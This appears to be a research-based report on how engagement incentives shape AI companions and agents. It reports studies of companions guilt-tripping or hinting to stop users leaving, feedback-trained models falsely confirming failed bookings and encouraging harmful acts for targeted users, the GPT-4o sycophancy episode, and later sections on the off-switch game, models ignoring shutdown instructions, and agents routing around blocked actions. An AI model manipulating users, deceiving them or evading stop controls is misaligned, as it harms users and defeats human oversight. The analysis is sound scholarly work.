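Some people wouldn't call two of the six tactics manipulative, because a friend might well say "You're leaving already?" out of politeness, or ask where someone is going. Between 17% and 20% of the replies from the five apps used one of the other four tactics.

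### What "up to 14 times" means

De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with people, registering their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a favourable analysis afterwards. In the main experiment, 1,161 participants chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then had to send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, chosen at random. The experiment didn't test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

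The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 people read a single goodbye and a fictional app's reply, then rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something to come | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
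| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Hurt at being abandoned | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The widely repeated claim that manipulation increases engagement "up to 14 times" comes from the first two rows. It is based on how many messages people sent after saying goodbye and getting one particular reply: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." They sent an average of 3.60 messages after that reply, compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell. This is nearly 16 times as many, so the 14 seems to be the increase alone.

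The multiple is large mainly because the baseline is tiny. An average of 0.23 messages means that at least three-quarters of the people who got a neutral farewell wrote nothing more. The hint added an average of about three messages and 82 seconds to conversations with Jessie. The experiment doesn't show that people use an app 14 times as much, or that they come back more often.

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell did, but some of this extra engagement came from people who were trying to leave politely. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to go, and 43% of participants replied courteously. One answered a string of emotional pleas by reassuring the chatbot and telling it to take care of itself.

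### Why curiosity worked better than guilt

Jessie's hint left out what the "one more thing" was, so anyone who wanted to know had to reply. In the sample of continued conversations, every participant who received the hint expressed curiosity, often by asking what it was.

Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hint kept people talking. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. This is consistent with people sending a quick protest before leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The appeal "I exist solely for you" may have reduced people's curiosity, perhaps because they found it needy.

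A 15-minute conversation is a weak test of guilt, because people rarely feel guilty about leaving someone they have just met. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15, but the experiment did not test the guilt-based replies. Results might be quite different in long relationships.

In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), a podcast, De Freitas says that people are poor at noticing manipulation that works through a fear of missing out. His own data suggest that they notice it to some extent. Readers rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but didn't hold it against the app. Noticing may still offer some protection. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, reports that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they think the reply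 is meant to manipulate them.

Readers who saw the companion use cruder tactics, such as pleading with the user or restraining them, were much more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, and more of them thought the company deserved to be sued. They were judging one message from an app they had never used, so their ratings are weak evidence of how many real customers would leave. But if the ratings are roughly right, a company has reason to drop the pleading and keep the hints, which would make the problem harder to see.

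### Goodbyes in longer relationships

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were about 18 to 25 years old. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Six had used general chatbots, such as ChatGPT or Grok, as their partners.

Participants described companions that ended each turn with a follow-up question. One man told his companion he was feeling down, and talking about it made him feel better. The companion then kept the conversation going by asking whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief".

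Some companions claimed to need care. When a student said he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman said her companion kept asking whether she really loved him and would not believe her when she swore she did.

A Replika user decided to delete the app after her exams because she no longer needed the support. She said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything", a kind of guilt that a 15-minute experiment would miss.

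Another woman's companion would angrily block her during arguments. Winning him back used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay for more. This is only one person's account, but it is the study's clearest link between a companion's behaviour and the company's income.

A woman wanted to end her relationship with a character on Character.AI because it had become possessive. The character wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it wasn't real, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship. Her reaction is a reason to doubt that reminding users they are talking to a machine helps much. According to Karpas, most US bills on chatbot safety require such reminders.

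A user had created this character and based him on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the model may only have been playing that part. That makes it less likely that the company wanted the threat, but the company still ran a service on which a character could make such a threat.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto their users". Their evidence shows what companions wrote and how users felt about it, but not who designed the behaviour or why. They recruited participants through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and some had already posted publicly about their relationships. Participants also chose which parts of their chats to share. The study is therefore good evidence that such messages and reactions occur, but it can't show how common they are.

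### Deleting the app

While testing five companion apps, Rauh and colleagues told each companion they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. Linky's and Replika's companions asked why. HiWaifu's tried to make the user feel a little guilty but then disengaged, and Paradot's sent only a picture of its own blank face.

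The researchers sent only one such message per app, so a second attempt might have produced a different reply. Still, Nomi's companion pleaded hardest, and Nomi was the only app they had not criticized for being unclear about how to unsubscribe.

Other features give users something to lose if they leave. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day and used levels to track their "relationship" with a character. Across the five apps, Rauh and colleagues recorded 276 dark patterns and 171 cases of human-like presentation, most often suggestions that the character had feelings or other inner states.

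Emotional wording can also appear on the screen for deleting an account. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Character.AI's 2025 deletion screen, which warned users that they would lose their characters, chats and posts, and also "the love that we shared". One Reddit user called the message manipulative and worried about its effect on children.

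The warning about lost chats helps users decide whether to leave, but the line about love does not. The line about love is also stronger evidence of the company's intent than anything a companion writes in a chat. A chatbot's replies are generated during the conversation, but this was a standard message on a screen the company controlled, so someone there presumably wrote or approved it. The evidence covers only one company, and the wording may have changed since.

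Some users need little prompting to feel guilty about leaving. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion when they deleted their account or just stopped using it. A companion that says it is hurt or afraid could make these feelings worse.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that people who chose to end their relationship with an AI companion, and saw the ending as final, were better able to find closure. Companion platforms generally assume that relationships will continue indefinitely and do not plan for their end.

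### When people can't stay away

Many people who want to give up chatbots find it hard even when nothing pleads with them to stay. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. They identified three main types:

- In 125 cases, people had become absorbed in fictional worlds and characters.
- In 86 cases, people had become emotionally attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant.
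- In 13 cases, people could not stop asking questions and looking things up.

Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts or behaviour, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. People often tried to stop by deleting the app or account, but one person who had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account still could not quit. Overall, people said in 13 entries that cutting down or stopping directly had helped, and in 15 that it hadn't.

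Replacing the chatbot with something similar looked more promising for people absorbed in role-play. In 18 of 19 entries by role-players about writing, drawing, gaming or other hobbies, the user said the hobby had helped. Spending more time with other people helped all four companion users who reported trying it, but none of the three role-players. These numbers are far too small to settle what works.

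Shen and colleagues think chatbots are hard to give up mainly because people can get exactly what they want from them with very little effort. Among entries on attachment to a companion, 11 pointed to emotional manipulation and 13 to the chatbot's constant agreement. This evidence suggests that clingy replies to a user's goodbye are only a small part of why people come back.

The researchers found these posts by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so the sample can't show how common the problem is. The posts are also users' own descriptions of themselves rather than diagnoses. Psychologists disagree about whether "addiction" is the right word, as they do with social media.

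### Perhaps people stay because it helps

In the Elon University survey, 59% of people who use AI for social or emotional purposes said it gives them the support they need (Imagining the Digital Future Center). De Freitas's earlier research found that companions can reduce loneliness. An autistic participant in Chen and Hiniker's study felt that his companion understood his family problems and thought the $40 he paid was worth it for his mental health.

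These benefits are a good reason not to treat every long conversation as a harm, but they don't justify the replies to goodbyes. In the follow-up experiment, people who received the hint stayed longer than people who received a neutral farewell, though both groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally. Flourish also shows that a companion can support users without pressuring them to stay.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers who rely too much on companions, similarly advises designers to keep companions warm and attentive but never let them express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves.

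The long-term effects are less certain. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which, for some groups, investing in an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with other people. De Freitas and colleagues say researchers still need to study how repeated manipulative goodbyes affect users in everyday life, and how such goodbyes affect adolescents.

### Do companies do this on purpose?

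The most plausible innocent explanation is that companions imitate the human writing they learn from, in which hosts urge guests to stay and lovers beg each other not to leave. A companion playing a possessive boyfriend may cling to the user even if no one at the company asked for longer sessions. Training a model on replies that keep users talking could also unintentionally strengthen the habit.

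The mix of tactics in the app tests gives this explanation some support. Companions pleaded more often than they hinted, although in the experiments pleading kept people for less than half as long as hinting and made readers far more likely to want to quit. Companies that had carefully chosen replies to delay users without driving them away would probably have used hints most, but they may have optimised badly or measured something else.

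De Freitas and colleagues think the contrast with Flourish suggests that a company's aims affect how its companion behaves. That may be right, but Flourish also differs from the other apps in subject and style, and a wellness coach has less reason to pretend to grab a user's arm. De Freitas has said that companies may not always realise that their chatbots behave this way, according to msg global, a company that employs one of his co-authors.

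The best evidence of intent would be internal company documents, such as instructions for how a companion should respond to a goodbye, or records of a test in which the company compared several farewells and kept the one that led to the longest sessions. Staff warnings that managers ignored would show that the company knew what its companion was doing, even if they didn't show that this was the original purpose. Such documents became public in the Amazon case only because the FTC sued.

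Outsiders could investigate why a companion pressures users to stay. If they knew which model the app used, they could give that model the same conversations without the company's instructions. If the model replied with a polite goodnight while the app's companion pleaded with the user to stay, the company's instructions or training would be the likely cause. Outsiders could also check whether companions pressure free users more than subscribers, or whether the rate jumps after an update.

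It would be simpler to repeat the original test. De Freitas and colleagues collected the replies no later than May 2025, and the companies have since had more than a year to read about the results. If PolyBuzz still tried to delay users after 59% of goodbyes, its maker could hardly claim to be unaware of the problem.

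## How does the wish to keep users get into an AI model?

An AI companion can plead with a user not to leave even if nobody at the company wrote the plea or asked for it. A company that wants people to come back needs a number to track, such as return visits, messages per conversation or thumbs-up ratings. Its engineers then train a model to raise that number, or test several versions and release the one that raises it most. Neither method specifies how the model should raise the number, so if flattery works, the company ends up with a model that flatters users, and it may not notice until they complain.

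Ruth's assistant, for example, could stop after moving her dinner booking, or it could ask whether she has thought about a present. People tend to answer questions, so a company that trains its assistant to get replies will end up with one that asks more questions, including some that Ruth would rather not get.

A company's wish to keep users can reach its chatbot's behaviour by four routes:

- The company trains the model on user feedback, such as ratings, or on behaviour, such as whether people kept talking.
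- It gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the one with the best figures. Engineers call this an A/B test.
- It writes instructions, known as a system prompt, which the model receives before every conversation and users normally don't see.
- It builds features around the model, such as notifications or messages that the chatbot sends first.

The evidence is much stronger for training and A/B tests than for instructions and features.

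### Training on what users do

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from the companion app Chai. The researchers trained a "reward model", much smaller than the chatbot, to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score. Conversations became up to 70% longer, even though the reward model did not change the chatbot itself.

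A further test compared three reward models over 30 days. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, one whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another version, and one whether both would happen. The table shows the gains over a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
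| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative. If 100 out of 1,000 new users would normally be active on day 30, a 30% gain makes it 130.

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Choosing replies that users accepted barely lengthened conversations, but the increase in returning users was twice as large. So a company that wants retention doesn't necessarily need to prolong each conversation. Chai also had the lowest rate of manipulative replies to users' goodbyes among the five companion apps that used them in De Freitas and colleagues' test, though its models had probably changed by then.

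Return visits are difficult to train on directly, because it is hard to tell which replies brought someone back a week later. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, faced this problem with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In simulated conversations, choosing replies for their predicted effect on return visits raised retention only about half as much as choosing them using a mixture of 26 signals, such as users expressing appreciation or gaining an insight.

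Rewarding only one signal, users agreeing with the chatbot, produced 95% of the mixture's gain in predicted retention. But the simulated users also wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. A company that tracked only retention could have mistaken this for a success. The exact percentage deserves little weight because it comes from a second model's predictions, which Zhu and colleagues trust to rank the rewards but not to measure their effects.

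Training on ratings can also lead a chatbot to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it told them that a booking had failed because of a technical error. After training, it told them that the failed booking had gone through. In therapy-style conversations, it began to encourage drug use or theft when users wanted encouragement.

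In another experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such replies. The trained chatbot still encouraged those users but gave nearly everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change.

The problem was hard to fix. Mixing safety examples into the training data helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the false booking confirmations, but the chatbot then began talking users out of booking.

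The simulated users were language models, so these experiments can't show how often real users would provoke such behaviour. The experiments also rewarded user approval rather than longer use. Still, they show that good average results are weak reassurance, because harm to 2% of users hardly affects an average.

### Choosing the version people return to

In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta describes in unusual detail its use of A/B tests on the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training relied mainly on paid reviewers, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Meta also selected training examples using predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

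Meta then spent a week comparing each new model with the current one. It measured "breadth", roughly how regularly people used the characters, and "depth", how much they used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight models it released between August 2024 and April 2025 raised both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's about 71% of the time, but depth fell by 2.9% and the replies were full of emojis. The engineers had optimised the model so heavily for the reward model's predictions that its replies stopped matching what people liked. They now treat any rate above 65% as a warning.

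The A/B test caught this mistake because engagement fell, so it could not have caught a change that raised engagement at users' expense. Meta also checked its models for safety and for faults such as preachiness, but its main measures of success were breadth and depth.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

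Users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the version based on the users' response.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that people in the test had also been more likely to come back to this version every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found this version too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but doesn't mention whether people return daily.

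OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, and users immediately started mocking it. One asked whether a café for soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and went back to a version from March. That version seems to have been too flattering as well, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised "the last couple of" updates in a post.

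The episode is good evidence that ratings and A/B tests can favour flattery, and that a company may release a flattering model despite its own experts' doubts. It is weaker evidence of a plan to hold on to users, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days and says it never intended the behaviour.

### Instructions and features

OpenAI first responded to the model's sycophancy by changing its system prompt, on the Sunday night before it withdrew the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to use system prompts to steer ChatGPT away from sycophancy. A company could just as quickly use a system prompt to encourage a model to hold on to users. It is hard to establish whether any has done so, because system prompts are usually private.

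The content of the instructions matters more as models get better at following them. Between the second and eighth versions of Meta's models, the rate at which characters departed from their descriptions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Users want this from characters they design, but it also means that a character described as a jealous boyfriend will probably act more like one, whether a user or the company wrote the description.

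Meta also provides some evidence on product features. At first, its characters could send pictures only when users asked. The next version let the model send one unasked when it judged that a picture would improve the conversation. That version raised breadth by a further 2.1%, although it also included other improvements.

An unrequested picture in the middle of a chat is a mild example. A message sent while the app is closed can start a new session. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research that identified notifications and agreeable replies as features that might encourage addictive use, but this doesn't tell us how large their effect is. A company could measure the effect of notifications by turning them off for a random group of users.

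### What DarkBench measures

For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern and gave them to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three AI models then judged the replies for these patterns. On a sample that people also judged, the AI judges agreed with them about "user retention", one of the six categories, 81% to 88% of the time.

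A reply counts as user retention if the chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship with the user. On average, the models did this in 77% of conversations. The rate was lowest for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 41%, and highest for Meta's Llama 3 70B, at 97%.

These rates are high partly because the users in the prompts ask for friendship. In one, a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to writes, "i could really use a friend right now". Some friendly replies would be misleading, such as those implying that the chatbot is human. But the category also includes ordinary kindness, and the prompts don't test what happens when a user tries to leave.

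The scores don't follow business incentives closely either. Mistral 7B, which people can download and run without paying its maker, scored 93%. Among Anthropic's four models alone, scores ranged from 41% to 84%.

Kran and colleagues couldn't test the private system prompts that companies use in their products. All 14 models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and there appear to be no published retention scores for the leading models of December 2026. Later researchers have reused DarkBench, but not always its user retention category. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested on-screen warnings about only the other five categories.

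### What developers say they optimise for

Companies differ in how openly they pursue engagement. Meta's researchers say they aim to increase the breadth and depth of engagement, and Chai's researchers call it the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot. Slingshot AI treats retention as one aim alongside signs of progress in therapy.

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". In 2025 a spokesperson told the New York Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But people also returned more often to the April version, which flattered them, so a higher return rate doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT is more useful.

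The update also went against OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company's release process did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such problems even when A/B tests look good.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 and was less inclined to validate whatever users said. ChatGPT now also suggests breaks during long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that MIT researchers found GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises much better. It still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots, which is when a person trying to leave would most need a good answer.

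Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The message shows that a change made for users' safety had become a commercial problem within about two months, although a company can also pursue such a goal by making its product more useful.

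### Adverts and subscriptions

A company that charges a flat fee pays for the computing behind every extra message, so it has a reason to keep conversations short. Computing costs influenced a decision at Chai, where researchers found that drafting 16 replies instead of four made conversations about 14% longer but stayed with four, partly because doubling the number of drafts doubles the cost.

A company that charges a flat fee still wants regular users, so its ideal customer may be someone who opens the chatbot for a few minutes every day. Tests of how long a chatbot prolongs a conversation would miss much of the company's effort to create that habit.

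Advertising makes longer conversations more valuable when advertisers pay for each view. If they pay for each sale, a short chat that ends in a purchase may be worth more, and the risk shifts from wasted time to biased advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an experiment in which a chatbot steered shoppers towards sponsored products. Fewer than a quarter noticed, and labelling the products "Sponsored" made no significant difference.

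### Is heavy use a bad sign?

People also return to a chatbot because it helps them. Slingshot AI trained a new version of Ash on its mixture of signals and compared it with the old one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who came back was 2.15 percentage points higher with the new version after one day and 2.60 points higher after seven. Users of the new version also showed more insight and more often took constructive steps in their lives.

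This trial is the best evidence here that retention and benefit can rise together. But the company tested its own product and used AI models to infer the benefits from what users wrote. The trial did not measure whether users' symptoms improved. Users also agreed with the new version more often, which could reflect either better support or more flattery.

Studies have linked heavy use to both better and worse outcomes. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which people who used Ash more had larger improvements in depression. But in a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* cautions that such correlations don't show cause. Lonely people may turn to ChatGPT more, and people may keep using Ash because it helps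 them.

Outsiders can rarely settle the question for a particular product, because they can't see the training rewards or the versions the company rejected. Even Meta's detailed paper doesn't specify whether "depth" counts minutes, messages or something else. Companies could learn more from the A/B tests they already run by asking both groups a week later whether they were glad of the time they spent. If a new version raised use but left more people wishing they had stopped sooner, the company would know that the extra use was not a sign of usefulness.

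## Could the same incentives weaken the stop controls on AI agents?

A company that charges for completed work loses money when a customer stops an AI agent halfway, so it has some reason to make the stop control slow or hard to find. It may also gain from removing checks that interrupt the agent, because customers like agents that finish without bothering them. Evidence from 2026 shows that people often approve an agent's actions without looking closely, and that some agents have no documented way to stop them. But there appears to be no public evidence that a company has weakened a stop control to earn more.

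### The off-switch game

The best-known model of such incentives is about the machine, not the company that sells it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know exactly how much the action is worth to a human. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.
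- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero to the human.

The robot's only aim is to benefit the human. Suppose Ruth's assistant is such a robot, and the task it is considering is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If it acts at once, she can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1. If it waits for her decision, and she can tell whether the task would benefit her, she allows it only if it would, and can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = +7.

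Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone by subtracting the value of the better of the other two choices from the value of waiting. Here the incentive is 7 − max(1, 0) = 6. They prove that if the human always decides correctly, the incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The robot learns from the human's decision, so a robot that aims to benefit her has no reason to prevent it.

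The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If Ruth decides wrongly with probability *e* in both kinds of case, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is still better than +1 as long as she is wrong less than about 46% of the time. But a robot that is already certain the action is good learns nothing from her decision, so any chance of a mistake is a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

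### Putting a seller in the game

Suppose that a company decides whether Ruth's assistant has a stop control, and that it earns $1 for every run the assistant completes. The company earns $1 per run without the control but an average of $0.70 with it, because Ruth stops 30% of the runs. The control is worth 6 to Ruth, but it costs the company 30 cents per run. When Ruth stops a run, the robot in the game avoids a harm it was built to avoid, but the company loses $1.

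This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real product, and it makes several assumptions:

- Ruth recognises every bad run in time, and stopping it prevents all of the harm.
- The company earns nothing from a stopped run and spends nothing on computing.
- Ruth doesn't leave, complain or sue after a bad run.
- The price is fixed, and Ruth can't tell before she buys how well the control works.

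The last assumption matters a great deal, because a company gains from a weak control mainly when customers can't judge it in advance. Suppose Ruth's gains and losses are in dollars and already allow for the $1 price. If she knew the control worked, the company could charge $1.50 per completed run. It would then earn $1.05 on average and Ruth could still expect $6.65, so both would be better off than without the control.

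In some laboratory tests, models have kept working after an instruction to shut down, but a company would have the same incentive to make its agent harder to switch off even if the model always obeyed.

### Approval prompts slow the product

An approval prompt is a small stop control, because the agent pauses and acts only if the user agrees, but it is also a nuisance. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, originally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests.

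The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they checked plans more carefully than single commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent had asked but gave the user too little information to judge what the command would do.

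On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate AI check reviews riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so users see far fewer approval prompts. Anthropic said this was safer and let Claude work for longer without interruption. At business customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it submitted about 25% more code changes, though keener programmers may have been more likely to turn it on.

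A company with a commercial interest in fewer interruptions has therefore removed most of them by default. This didn't necessarily weaken the control, because the prompts were not working well. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

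In Ruth's example, a control that stops 13.6% of bad runs leaves her with an expected +1.8 and the company with $0.96 per run, while one that stops 89% gives her +6.3 and the company $0.73. If the company is paid per completed run, it can offer a prompt that looks like supervision but that people click through, and lose only 4 cents per run.

Anthropic replaced the weaker check with one that seems stronger, so its decision doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument. It also had less to lose than the company in the example, because when auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually finds another way to continue and the customer still gets a finished task.

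Anthropic's comparison warrants caution because the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own product. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which people who reviewed actions as the agent worked approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond the task, or 40%, compared with 86% in Anthropic's test. The tasks were different, but people may be better reviewers than Anthropic's figure suggests.

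Auto mode also did slightly worse on real cases than in the experiment with testers. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approvals don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

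Training on user feedback, which can teach a chatbot to flatter, could also make later agents harder to supervise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that a tired user's approval looks the same as a careful user's, so training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that people approve quickly. In the off-switch game, the human's decision carries information about whether the action is good, but here it would mostly reflect how tired she is. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it in a product.

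### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People who stop approving each step may still be supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

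Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it makes the stop control more important, because users now rely on it to catch problems they could previously catch at the approval prompts. The most common reason for interrupting was to add missing information or correct Claude (32%), while 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

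These figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. They also come from one product used mostly by programmers, who may notice a bad command sooner than Ruth would notice a bad email. And they date from before auto mode became the default, so the pattern may have changed.

The longest turns are getting longer, which makes it less likely that anyone is watching. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic says that by August the robotics company Nuro was using Claude Code to run research agents overnight. Nuro's engineers review the results in the morning, too late to interrupt the agents.

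### Charges per use reward long runs

Businesses that build on AI models usually pay by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes, so an agent that keeps retrying a failed step keeps adding to the bill. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, the head of the software company Maxio, discovered what his agent had spent over a weekend.

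Charging by the token gives sellers an incentive to increase the number of tokens they bill for. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows in theory how a seller could overstate that number without raising suspicion, because the customer can't see how the model divided up the text. In an example from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), a seller bills a customer for seven tokens when the model used four to produce the same words. Neither paper is evidence that a real seller has done this. Both are about miscounting, so they also don't show that the same incentive would lead a seller to make an agent hard to stop.

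Sellers also offer spending limits, which is some evidence against that idea, since a company determined to prolong runs would be unlikely to offer them. According to *Provider spend caps as the last brake for AI agents* (2026), a guide by the software company Guildwise HQ, both OpenAI and Anthropic let customers set a limit beyond which the model refuses further requests. But OpenAI's ordinary spending alerts only notify customers, which is little help if they are asleep or at dinner, and customers have to turn on the hard limit separately.

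Ruth pays a flat fee, so the company saves money on computing when she stops a run. The temptation to prolong runs should therefore be strongest with customers who pay by the token. These are mostly businesses and programmers, who are better placed than Ruth to set a limit and check the bill.

### Background work hides what is running

Ruth can stop an agent only if she knows it is running. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that six business platforms could produce agents that start by themselves, for example when an email arrives or a database changes, and then work without any human involvement. For 12 of the 30, they found either no way to monitor usage or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

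Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n had none, although they could act on their own. Some business platforms offered only a way to stop all agents at once or withdraw the agent from use. A company that has one agent answering customers and another paying invoices may hesitate to use a control that shuts down both.

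Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to step in once a task had begun. This is a particular problem for agents that can fill in forms and buy things.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public information up to the end of 2025 and did not test the controls. They may therefore have missed stop options that companies didn't document, or recorded some that don't work. Companies may also have added controls since then.

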